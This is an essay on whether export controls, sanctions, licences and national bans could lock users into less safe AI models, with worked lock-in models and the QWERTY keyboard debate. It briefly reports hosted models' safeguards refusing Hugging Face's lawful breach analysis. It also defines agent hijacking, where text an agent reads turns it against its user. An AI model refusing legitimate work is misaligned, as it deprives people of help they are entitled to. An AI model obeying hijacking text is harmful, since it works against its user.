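# Could access politics lock in less safe AI systems for decades?

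## How law and company policy decide which AI systems people can use

Access politics is the contest over who may legally use which AI systems. Governments limit access with export controls, sanctions and bans, and companies limit it with licences, regional blocks and lists of approved customers. The systems are mostly large language models, which power chatbots, coding assistants and, increasingly, agents that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the strongest ones, so a decision by either government or by a single company can determine which systems a hospital in Nairobi can choose from.

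The stated purpose of many of these decisions is safety or national security, but they could have the opposite effect. People shut out of one system will build on another, and if that one is less safe and hard to leave, they may depend on it for a long time. This can happen whether Washington holds back an American model or a government bans a Chinese one.

### Hosted models and open weights

A finished model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine the model's output for a given input. Access depends most on who holds the file.

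A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and its weights stay there. Users send text and receive answers through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets other software call the model). The provider can correct a fault for every user overnight, and can just as easily close an account or switch off the whole model.

Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese models, places such releases on a gradient of openness that starts with models only the developer can use. Few developers reach the other end by also publishing their training data and code, which many people think the term "open source" requires. Once someone has downloaded a copy, the developer has no technical means of recalling it. The developer can delete the download page, and a court can forbid use of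 the model, which may be enough to make a bank delete its copy, but any remaining copies still work on machines with enough computing power. The developer also cannot push a fix to copies it does not control, so each holder has to download and install the new version.

People often alter open weights before using them. One way is fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further for a particular task, such as summarising discharge letters in one hospital's house style. The result is a derivative model, the term for any model made by altering another. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, anything people had already built on the old ones would keep running.

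Many models are available both as a service run by the developer and as weights that others can download. The Chinese developer DeepSeek runs its own app and also publishes weights, which a cloud company in Frankfurt can host. Using DeepSeek may therefore mean sending data to China or to a server in the same building, and the law often treats the two differently.

### The instruments

Export controls on AI began with chips and have moved towards models. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended them to the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted open models because it judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the threat (Caixin Global, 2025). The Trump administration chose not to enforce that rule. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told the American company Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person could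 use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic switched both off for everybody. The department let selected organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026).

The legal theory behind the letter may matter for longer than the letter did. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two ways in which the theory was new. The department treated a model itself, and not only its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated remote access through an API as an export, although its own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the underlying technology is not transferred. A bill before Congress would have granted the power to regulate remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department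 lacked it. One of Anthropic's customers, a firm with staff in Canada, sued on the ground that the department had exceeded its authority. Lifting the restrictions did not settle whether it had. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security has since made a rule on remote access, which BIS (2026) announced on 15 November, but the rule covers access to advanced AI chips and servers in third countries, not access to models.

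Sanctions target a company and affect its products only indirectly. In July 2026, American officials accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of large-scale distillation, meaning that it trained its own model on the outputs of American ones. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". The Entity List limits what others may export to a company but does not by itself stop anyone from using the company's products, whereas Treasury sanctions can forbid Americans to deal with the company at all. Bessent only threatened these measures, and by mid-August the weights of Kimi K3, the model that had prompted the officials' concern, were openly distributed.

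Providers also restrict access without any government order. Anthropic, which already refused to serve China, announced in September 2025 that it would also refuse companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by entities in China or another region it does not support. A Chinese-owned subsidiary in Singapore can therefore be refused because of its ownership.

AI companies have given approved users early access to some models since at least 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages and shared it early with chosen partners so that people would have time to study its effects. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and gave it to a short list of companies that could use it to repair their own systems. OpenAI soon released a comparable model in much the same way, through a programme named Daybreak. Leicht's *Cut Off* describes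 allied governments scrolling down Anthropic's announcement and finding only a limited selection of American corporations. The American government then began to help decide who got access. On 26 June it let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, and OpenAI agreed to let officials screen the first users of its own new model (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). OpenAI described the screening as a short-term step.

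Leicht expects the opposite, a lasting queue in which the security services come first, vetted defenders next and the general public some months later. Misuse is part of the reason, but each additional user of a frontier model also takes up scarce computing power, so a provider short of chips loses less by turning away a foreign customer than an ordinary software seller would. The RUSI commentary accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers but objects to how they come about. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary government previews of new models above a classified capability threshold. The European Union's AI Act also lets officials demand access to models, but on a published statutory basis. A company or country that loses out under the American system cannot find out where the threshold is and has nobody to appeal to.

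National bans on Chinese AI chatbots began in the weeks after DeepSeek became famous. On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, which effectively blocked its app and website. Italian firms could still run DeepSeek's model weights on their own computers, since doing so sent no data to China.

The licence for an open-weight model can also exclude people. The licence for Llama 4, which the American company Meta released in April 2025, does not give individuals or companies based in the European Union the right to use the model, although they may use products that others build with it. Licences can also set financial terms. According to *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), by August 2026 Alibaba had followed Moonshot in seeking a share of revenue from outside companies that host its largest models.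 Earlier that year, Alibaba had offered the strongest version of one Qwen generation only through its own API, probably for commercial reasons, but it later resumed publishing weights.

### Beijing's draft controls

The supply of Chinese open weights, which looked permanent for most of 2025 and 2026, is now less certain. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported talks between Chinese authorities and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. On 16 October, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), Announcement No. 48, set out a formal proposal by two ministries to add 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Beijing had already added battery-making technologies to the catalogue in July 2025, according to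 CSET's English translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025).

How much the proposal would change depends on how a model travels. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, set out the ministry's explanation for the state news agency Xinhua:

| How a Chinese model reaches a foreign user | Treatment under the October 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software service | Outside the controls |
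| Small version running on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release of a listed technology | Automatic licence, close to immediate |
| Technology already public through open release or papers | Outside the controls |
| Restricted model installed on servers abroad | Inside the controls, with easier terms on the exporter's own overseas cloud |

The outright prohibitions include AI that generates and mutates malicious code. AI that helps find software vulnerabilities is in the restricted group, for which exporters can apply for a licence. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026).

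Public comment closed on 15 November 2026, and as far as public reporting shows the catalogue was still a draft in early December. One part of the announcement took effect immediately, and since 16 October exporters have had to register before they transfer a listed technology or license it for use abroad. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered for open releases and overseas licensing, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, whose posts are the basis of *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The account also said that companies could carry on selling "as usual", as quoted in Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026). The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), reads the move as a signal that Beijing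 could cut off access, though it is not doing so now. Webster, writing two months before the draft, had argued that officials would curb open releases only once the security risks outweighed the gains in money and reputation. He added that a country some six months behind the American frontier can first see what problems arise there.

The US Commerce Department's June letter counted remote use as an export, whereas the Chinese ministries' October draft would leave remote use alone and regulate transfers of the technology itself. Under the Chinese draft, foreign users would not need a licence to use a hosted service, but that is also the form of access a provider can shut off at any time.

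### What legal access leaves out

A user has legal access to an AI system if they may lawfully obtain and run it. They may still be unable to afford it or have no staff who can make it work, and the system may not be any good. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) makes a related distinction between available systems and accessible ones. Solaiman, who heads global policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models for download, lists cost, technical usability and usefulness (such as whether the model handles the user's language) as the factors that make an available system accessible. Many researchers could not afford the hardware to run the largest version of Llama 3, although it was free to download, while people with no technical training use ChatGPT every day even though it is closed.

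Company safeguards can block even paying, lawful customers. When Hugging Face tried to analyse a break-in to its own systems in July 2026, it first turned to leading hosted models. Their safeguards blocked the work because the analysis meant sending in real attack code, and the providers could not tell an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face instead ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 on its own hardware, though no law had prompted the switch. Uren lists lower prices and the freedom to keep data in-house among American firms' other reasons for choosing Chinese open-weight models, and neither concerns legal access. If such reasons account for most adoption, changing the law will have little effect on it.

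### The argument in five premises

The case that access politics could lock in less safe AI for decades breaks down into five claims. All of them are in dispute.

1. Legal access steers adoption. People and organisations mostly end up with the systems that law and company policy leave open to them. The rival view is that price and quality decide, and that restrictions leak.

2. What remains accessible is less safe. "Safe" covers several things here. Alignment is how far a model's own behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop people from using it for harm. There is also resistance to agent hijacking, an attack in which text that an agent reads makes it act against its user. A model can do well on one and badly on another. And the restricted model may be the more dangerous of the two, since danger is often the reason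 for restricting it.

3. Adoption becomes costly to reverse. Around a model its users build a toolchain, meaning the prompts, tests, interfaces and other software that work with it, and they may have fine-tuned derivatives as well. The claim is that this adds up to lock-in, where leaving costs more than a better system would gain them. Sceptics reply that many firms use several models at once and can swap one for another in an afternoon.

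4. Safety cannot be improved enough without leaving. A safety upgrade is a change that makes a system already in use safer, whether by updating the model, surrounding it with other software or replacing it. The premise is that the upgrades open to users who stay put will fall short. Against it stands the possibility that the next version from the same developer, or a good filter from somebody else, closes the gap.

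5. All this persists for decades. Models themselves go out of date within a year or two, so whatever lasts has to be something else, such as institutions, skills, contracts or a family of models whose faults pass from one generation to the next. Whether any of these lasts so long is the most open question of the five.

The argument needs all five premises. If the first is false, people may still depend on unsafe systems, but access politics is not the cause. If the second is false, the systems they are stuck with are no worse than the ones they missed. If the third is false, they leave, and if the fourth is false, they stay but the system improves. Someone who gave each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give the whole argument about 17 per cent. Without the fifth premise, the argument still supports a smaller claim, that access politics can leave people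 with less safe AI for some years. A person could accept that and still think it far-fetched that the problem would last decades.

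## What lock-in is, and how a worse technology can win

Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether buyers who each choose sensibly can still collectively get stuck with the worse of two technologies. People who fear that adopting an AI system will be hard to reverse draw on that debate. They often treat path dependence, lock-in, network effects and switching costs as one thing, although a change in the law affects each differently.

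### Path dependence, lock-in and their causes

An outcome is path dependent if it depends on the order of earlier events and not only on the present merits of the options. The economist Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) illustrates this with an island where cars arrive more or less all at once and nobody has a habit of driving on either side. When enough drivers happen to favor one side, everyone else joins them. A chance event as small as a dog running into the road may determine which side that is. If both sides are equally good, the islanders lose nothing.

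Such a process may end in lock-in, when switching to a better technology is no longer worth the money and effort. Users can also become locked in without any accident, for instance by signing a ten-year contract.

Most accounts of lock-in rely on increasing returns to adoption, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Some of these returns come from experience, as when designers improve an aircraft after seeing it in service. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a version for language models, in which more users supply more data and the data improve the model. This loop is probably weaker for an open-weight model, because its developer does not see what people do with copies on other machines. Returns can also diminish. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. A hosted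 model may also have diminishing returns for a while if its provider is short of chips.

Network effects are increasing returns that come from other users. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, calls them direct when users gain from one another's presence, as on a telephone network, and indirect when the gain comes through a related market, as when popular hardware attracts more software. Indirect effects probably matter more for language models. A clinic gains little directly when another clinic uses the same model, but it benefits from the add-ons, tutorials and people who know how to run the model that popularity attracts.

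*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the field, says that buyers face a switching cost when they want a new purchase to work with their own earlier ones, and a network effect when they want it to work with other people's. A hospital that was the only user of its system would feel no network effect, but it would still face a cost to leave. Part of that cost is learning the new system, which the hospital does only once. Another part is transactional, such as moving records, and the hospital would incur it again if it moved back. A team that knew a model well before a ban has therefore already incurred some of the cost of returning to it.

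### Arthur's model

Arthur first circulated his model in 1983 and published it in the *Economic Journal* in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. The paper went through 14 rewrites in between, according to IIASA, the research institute near Vienna that issued the working paper.

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time, each when an old machine wears out, so nobody can wait to see what others do. A buyer compares what A and B would pay at that moment, takes the better one and keeps it for good. Each payoff has two parts: a fixed sum that depends on the buyer's taste, and a bonus of *r* points for every earlier adopter of the same technology. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A, by *g* points, and the other half prefer B by as much. (Arthur lets *g* and *r* differ between the two groups, which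 changes the odds but not the basic result.)

Early on, buyers follow their tastes, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each arrival, as if by coin toss. Once A's lead exceeds *g*/*r*, the bonus outweighs taste even for buyers who prefer B. From then on everyone picks A, and each choice widens the lead. The same happens for B if it gets that far ahead. If *g* is 2 points and *r* is 0.1, the critical lead is 20, and one technology will eventually pass it, after a little over 400 arrivals on average. Either technology is equally likely to win.

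In this model, the market splits evenly under constant or diminishing returns, because chance differences in the order in which buyers arrive average out. Under increasing returns, one technology takes the whole market, and an observer who knew every buyer's tastes but not that order could not predict which. The winner need not be the technology that would have been best in the long run. Small taxes and subsidies stop working once the lead is large, because the leader's advantage grows with every sale. Arthur concludes that a government with a clear favourite does best to influence adoption at the outset.

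Arthur left a good deal out of his model. Nobody owns either technology, so no firm can cut its price to win early buyers. Returns keep rising forever, although Arthur notes that both technologies can survive if the gains from experience run out. And a technology's value to a buyer depends only on past adopters. Farrell and Klemperer think this last assumption suits learning from experience better than most network effects, since a buyer who wants others to use the same technology also cares who will adopt it later. But foresight can make an early lead even more powerful if everyone takes past success as the best guide to future success.

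### What a ban does, in numbers

Suppose that all buyers agree that one of two AI systems is safer and better. It is worth 10 points to a newcomer plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and the other is worth 8 plus 0.1. With no restriction, the first buyer takes the safer system and so does everyone after. Now suppose that the law bars the safer system for a time, and that everyone who arrives meanwhile takes the other one. When the ban ends, the next buyer faces this choice:

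| Adopters during the ban | Value of the safer system | Value of the other system | Next buyer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | Safer system |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | Safer system |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | Either |
| 30 | 10 | 11 | Other system |

The threshold is 20 adopters, which is the 2-point difference in quality divided by the 0.1 bonus. If the ban ends before the threshold is reached, later buyers choose as they would have without it. If it ends afterward and nothing else changes, they keep choosing the less safe system indefinitely. Only the number of adopters matters, not the length of the ban, so a short ban when adoption is fast can have more effect than a long one when adoption is slow.

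The cut-off is this sharp only because all the buyers are alike. In Arthur's version, half of them prefer the less safe system to begin with. With the same numbers, a ban that gives that system its first 10 adopters lowers the safer system's chance of winning the market from 50% to about 25%.

Better quality can undo the lead. Suppose that after the ban that lasted for 30 adopters, the safer system gains 0.2 points in quality with each new arrival, while the other gains only its usual 0.1 per adopter. The gap starts at 1 point and shrinks by 0.1 each time, so the two draw level at 12 points after 10 more adopters, and newcomers then turn to the safer system. With a gain of only 0.1, it would never catch up. If its developer had kept selling elsewhere and had improved it at the faster rate throughout the ban, it would have been ahead by 16 points to 11 on the day the ban ended. Zhang and Zhang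 take the risk of lock-in seriously but note that rapid progress in language models works against stable dominance. However, catching up depends on the difference between the two rates of progress, and the less safe system may be improving quickly too.

The bonus may also run out. If it stopped at the fifteenth adopter, the other system would never be worth more than 9.5 points to a newcomer, and no ban, however long, would make newcomers prefer it. A subsidy could also win newcomers over to the other system, provided it came early. Just after the 30-adopter ban, a subsidy worth slightly more than 1 point would persuade the next buyer. Twenty adopters later, it would have to be worth more than 3 points.

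The example so far assumes that each buyer picks one system. Multihoming, or using several at once, weakens the effect because a user can adopt the safer system without losing the benefits of the other's popularity. Suppose that 11 of the 30 earlier adopters add the safer system once it is legal. They now count as adopters of both, so the next newcomer compares 11.1 for the safer system with 11 for the other and picks the safer one. Converters, which let one system work with what people have built for another, also help. With complete compatibility, both systems would get a bonus from all 30 adopters, and the newcomer would compare 13 with 11. Farrell and Klemperer cite the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that exclusive-dealing contracts are especially threatening in network markets because they stop customers from using a rival product alongside the first. An outright ban on the rival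 product also prevents this for as long as it lasts.

Switching costs can keep existing users on a less safe system after newcomers have begun choosing a safer one. Newcomers have to set up whichever system they pick, so these costs don't affect their choice. In the earlier example where the ban ended after 10 adopters, suppose the bonus depends on how many people use a system now. Newcomers choose the safer system because it is worth 10 points to them and the other is worth 9. If having to move takes 2 points off the safer system's value for existing users, it is worth only 8 to them, so they stay. They begin to leave once more than 10 newcomers have joined it. If moving took off 5 points, they would stay until more than 40 had joined. In a fast-growing market, the users who stay soon become a small minority, but they matter more if they are government ministries than if they are hobbyists.

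Sellers take switching costs into account when they set prices. In the simplest model that Farrell and Klemperer describe, a seller who knows that switching will cost a customer *s* prices the first purchase *s* below cost and the next one *s* above it. The customer pays the same in total as without switching costs. A low price today may therefore be a poor guide to what a system will cost once a customer depends on it. The later mark-up is harder to charge on an open-weight model that anyone may host, because the customer can keep the model and change hosts.

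### When lock-in is a mistake

Nobody in these examples makes a foolish choice, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that much of what economists call lock-in is not a market error either. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects, but no alternative would have been better. For example, a factory owner may choose how to power the machinery after taking into account that the choice will bind the plant for decades. It would also be first-degree path dependence if the law happened to favour one of two equally safe AI models.

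In second-degree path dependence, people regret a choice because it turns out to be worse than some alternative, though nobody could have known so at the time. For example, a regulator might approve one model over another years before anyone can measure how easily attackers hijack AI agents, then find that the rejected model resists hijacking better.

In third-degree path dependence, people passed up a feasible alternative even though somebody knew, or could have found out, that its benefits would exceed its costs. Liebowitz and Margolis call such an avoidable error remediable, and they count a case as third-degree even if the error can no longer be corrected.

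Lock-in is inefficient only if it results from an error that could be remedied. If no better choice existed, users have lost nothing. If the better choice became clear only in hindsight, users did as well as they could with what they knew, and switching now may cost more than it gains. Liebowitz and Margolis also count the expense of coordinating a switch, so lock-in isn't necessarily inefficient just because everyone would be happier if they all moved together.

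The figures from the longer ban illustrate this. After 30 people have adopted the less safe system, 100 newcomers arrive. If the newcomers join the 30, everyone ends up with 21 points. If the newcomers all choose the safer system while the 30 stay put, the newcomers get only 20 each, so they do better with the less safe system even if they coordinate perfectly. If the 30 switch as well, everyone gets 23, a gain of 2 points for each of 130 people, or 260 in all. If each of the 30 would lose 10 points by switching, or 300 in total, staying is right, however much people regret the ban. If each would lose only 5, or 150 in total, switching is worthwhile overall, but the 30 won't switch unless somebody compensates them, because each would lose 5 to gain 2. The lock-in is a remediable error if people know this and could arrange the compensation for less than the 110 points left over, but nobody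 does.

Liebowitz and Margolis expect that somebody usually will pay, and they explain why with one of Arthur's own examples. Technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10 and technology B only 4, but B's payoff rises faster with adoption. Arthur's buyers choose A and never switch, though B would serve a large number of them better. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that if each buyer's payoff depends on how many people eventually adopt, B is better once there are more than 30 adopters, and buyers who knew all the payoffs and expected that many would choose B from the start. If the early buyers never share in the later gains, B's owner can subsidise them and recover the money from later ones. Liebowitz and Margolis compare this to two towns competing for firms. With 100 firms expected, they calculate that the landowner in the better town could profitably spend up to 2,090 points on attracting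 them, and the other landowner only 1,450.

This is a good answer to the bare model, but it assumes that owners are well informed and have money to spend. Klemperer credits the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro with results that both support and weaken it. In their 1986 work, a firm whose network will be better later can win by pricing low early on, much as Liebowitz and Margolis suppose. But a technology with an owner also has an advantage over an open one, which nobody can promote at a loss. Their 1992 paper describes a firm that everyone buys from because they believe it could recapture the market with a better product, so it may never have to make one. Farrell and Klemperer judge that, overall, early adopters' preferences tend to count for too much. But later adopters can also switch to a new technology too readily, because they ignore what those left behind will lose.

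Klemperer thinks Liebowitz and Margolis's wider doubts about the importance of network effects are probably a minority view. Economists still dispute whether the QWERTY keyboard, or any other famous case, was an error that could have been remedied.

While a system is banned, its developer cannot offer early buyers a discount, and customers who can see that it is better cannot pay to have it. These market remedies, which Liebowitz and Margolis describe, are unavailable until the ban ends, and by then the early buyers have already chosen. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims of inferior lock-in in private markets, but added that "In nonmarket contexts less is known".

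Lock-in can also matter for AI safety when it isn't inefficient in this sense. If a regulator makes an honest mistake and switching to a safer system would now cost more than it gained, people may still be left with the less safe one for many years. Adoption can therefore be costly to reverse, as the third premise of the argument requires, without any remediable error. A government or a rival developer can pay for the switch if the gains exceed the costs, but otherwise it makes more sense to bring the costs down first.

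### When a less safe system wins without lock-in

A less safe system can also lead the market without lock-in. Safety often benefits people other than the buyer. A model's refusal to write malicious code is worth little to most of its users but a great deal to the people whose computers the code would have attacked. Suppose the safer system provides 10 points of benefit, 3 of them to third parties, and the less safe system provides 8, all to the buyer. The buyer gets 7 points from the safer system and 8 from the less safe one, and so chooses the less safe one even without a ban, earlier adopters or switching costs. Economists use the term "externality" for an effect on third parties that the buyer does not take into account.

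Some writers also use "lock-in" for what are mainly problems of externalities. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) uses "sociotechnical lock-in" for a situation in which individuals find it convenient to delegate thinking to AI and together degrade their shared standards of knowledge. Hila models it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do. The problem would remain even if everyone could change their habits without effort, because most of the benefit of each person's change would go to others.

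Buyers may also be unable to observe safety. The switching-cost models in Farrell and Klemperer's survey assume that customers know every product's quality before they buy. The survey contrasts these with models of experience goods, whose quality customers learn by trying them. Trying an AI system may not reveal how safe it is, because it may run for a year without facing the attack that would defeat it. If 3 of the 10 points are protection that the buyer would value but cannot detect, the buyer again compares 7 with 8. Credible test results would change this buyer's mind, but not the mind of a buyer who knows about the 3 points and gets none of the benefit. That buyer would need a different incentive, such as legal liability for the harm.

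Lifting a ban solves neither problem, because buyers choose the less safe system even when the safer one is legal. But either problem can lead to lock-in later. If 30 buyers have chosen the less safe system for either reason, and a new liability rule or a good test then restores the missing 3 points, a newcomer compares 10 with 11, as after the longer ban.

Lock-in can in turn make hidden faults worse. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a vendor that decides how much to spend on preventing harm and a customer that decides how closely to monitor the product. A customer who cannot credibly threaten to leave gains less from finding faults and so monitors less closely, and the vendor then spends less on prevention. In their numerical example, the chance of harm is 60 per cent if the vendor does nothing. The vendor's efforts reduce it to 37 per cent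 when the switching cost is high and to 27 per cent when it is low. In the model, strong independent audits reduce the chance of harm to zero at any switching cost, because they do not depend on the customer's bargaining power. Burnat and Davidson chose the parameters for illustration, so the direction of these effects means more than their size.

What buyers choose after a restriction ends can help show why a less safe system stays in use. If new buyers choose the safer system while existing users stay put, switching costs are the likely explanation. If new buyers also avoid the safer system, researchers can look at a market where both systems are legal and neither has many users yet. Buyers there have no earlier adopters to follow and no old system to leave. If they also prefer the less safe system, the reason is more likely to be its price or features, an externality, or buyers' inability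 to see how safe each system is.

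## The disputed evidence from keyboards, video recorders and other standards

Economists have searched the history of technology for markets where buyers ended up with the worse product even though its rivals were also legal. They have argued most about the QWERTY keyboard.

### How QWERTY won

The economic historian Paul David (1985) gave the standard account of the keyboard case in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his early typewriter by trial and error because its typebars, the metal arms that carried the letters, tended to jam. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873. Sales were poor, and at the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rivals soon sold machines without typebars, some with the letters DHIATENSOR in the main row, which can spell over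 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of such machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

David's explanation is touch typing, which typists first learned on Remingtons in the late 1880s. Offices bought the keyboard that trained typists knew, and learners chose the keyboard that offices had. Manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists because changing the keys was cheaper than retraining people. David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

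That mechanism could have locked in a good keyboard as easily as a bad one, so David needed a better system to show that QWERTY was the wrong one. He pointed to the layout that August Dvorak, a professor of education in Seattle, had patented in the 1930s. Dvorak put the most common letters in the middle row, with the vowels under the left hand. David's main evidence was a set of wartime US Navy experiments, which had supposedly found that faster typing on Dvorak's keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

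### The Navy study and the Strong study

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They described their search for the Navy report in *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in *Reason* magazine. The Navy Library and the Library of Congress could not produce a copy, and Liebowitz and Margolis finally got one from a group of Dvorak supporters in Vermont.

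In 1944 the Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak machines for two hours a day. After 83 hours their average speed had risen 75 per cent, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists, who had more training on QWERTY, started at 29 words a minute and improved by 28 per cent.

Nobody knows how the Navy picked the two groups. The Dvorak group typed slowly for people with above-average dexterity, so they may have had room to improve on any keyboard. The report gives no dexterity scores for the QWERTY group. The Navy also measured the two gains differently. For the Dvorak typists it compared the first test with the last, but for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, so some of their early progress counted as part of their starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that this change to the starting speed cut the measured QWERTY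 gain by almost half. Correcting for that alone would put the gain somewhere above 50 per cent. Dvorak owned the patent on his keyboard and was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies. By a later account, he ran the experiment himself.

Liebowitz and Margolis add that a ten-day payback implies a return of 2,200 per cent a year, which no firm with a large typing pool would turn down. This is a good reason to distrust the ten-day figure, but it does not rule out a smaller advantage, since, as David had pointed out, a firm that pays to retrain typists may lose them to another employer.

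Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, gave the later account of who ran the Navy experiment. In 1956 he tested the Dvorak keyboard for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. He retrained ten government typists on Dvorak, and they needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old QWERTY speed. He then gave them further training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong advised the government not to switch.

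Strong's experiment had better controls than the Navy's, but Strong was not neutral either. *The Dvorak Simplified Keyboard* (Parkinson, 1972), an article by a Dvorak enthusiast, quotes a 1949 letter in which Strong promised to do the utmost "in opposition to the change to new keyboards". The article also reports that much of the test material was apparently lost or destroyed, so nobody can reanalyse it. All 20 typists already knew QWERTY, so the experiment was relevant to whether the government should retrain its staff, but not to which keyboard would suit people who had never typed.

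### How much better Dvorak is

Later researchers found much smaller differences than the Navy did. Liebowitz and Margolis describe the two retraining studies in the table below. *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited* (West, 1998) reports one of the others, and the literature review *How bad is QWERTY really* covers the remaining two.

| Test | Method | Result for Dvorak |
|---|---|---|
| Western Electric, 1973 (6 typists) | 104 hours of retraining | 2.6% faster than their old QWERTY speed |
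| Kinkead, 1975 (22 people) | Timed letter pairs on QWERTY, then estimated Dvorak speed | 2.6% less time |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | 100 hours of retraining | Up to 97.6% of old QWERTY speed |
| West, 1998 (8 typists) | Timed common letter pairs on both keyboards | 4.0% faster |
| Cho, 2014 (15 people) | Scrambled the text so that neither layout was familiar | About 5% faster |

Experienced typists also speed up on QWERTY when they get more training, but neither retraining study had a comparison group that practised on QWERTY for the same number of hours. Kinkead and West avoided the problem of relearning by studying letter pairs, but their results may not hold for whole sentences. All the samples are tiny. Even so, the estimates that don't depend on retraining put Dvorak about 3 to 5 per cent ahead, and a 1983 study by Norman and Rumelhart also found a 5 per cent advantage. QWERTY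 is probably slightly worse than Dvorak for touch typists, but by much less than the Navy figures suggest.

Whether switching is worthwhile depends on how much someone types. At an hour a day, a 5 per cent gain saves about 18 hours a year. If relearning takes 100 hours, roughly what Strong found, it takes more than five years to recover that time. A professional who types for 1,500 hours a year would save 75 hours a year and recover the time in 16 months, but would also have to find employers with Dvorak machines, at least before computers let users change the layout in software. A beginner has no old habits to unlearn, so even a small advantage could be worth having if everybody else used Dvorak too.

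### Was it an accident?

Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute David's history. In the 1880s and 1890s most offices that bought a typewriter had no typist yet, so makers of other keyboards had a real chance. QWERTY evidently had serious competitors. Popular histories credit its victory to an 1888 speed contest in Cincinnati, won by a Remington user who was supposedly the only touch typist alive, but such contests were common. Within months, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes in Brooklyn on a Caligraph, which had a different keyboard. However, a contest between champions on different machines is weak evidence about the layouts, and Dvorak's did not exist yet.

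Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that QWERTY was a clever design for its first machine. Sholes could not keep all the typebars apart, so he placed typebars side by side if their letters rarely occur together. Galbraith and Kay report that typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, about 145,000 words long, would have used neighbouring typebars in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout, so Dvorak's keyboard would have been worse on a typewriter of the 1870s.

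This undermines David's claim that QWERTY began as an accident, but it does not explain why the keyboard outlived the machine. New typewriters that let the typist see the print took over after 1900 and made Sholes's arrangement of typebars much less important. Galbraith and Kay answer that no later layout offers enough to justify a change, and that hardly anyone changes the layout even on a computer, where doing so is free. But relearning still takes weeks. Kay's earlier paper, *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), also used text searches but judged that the results strongly supported David's arguments.

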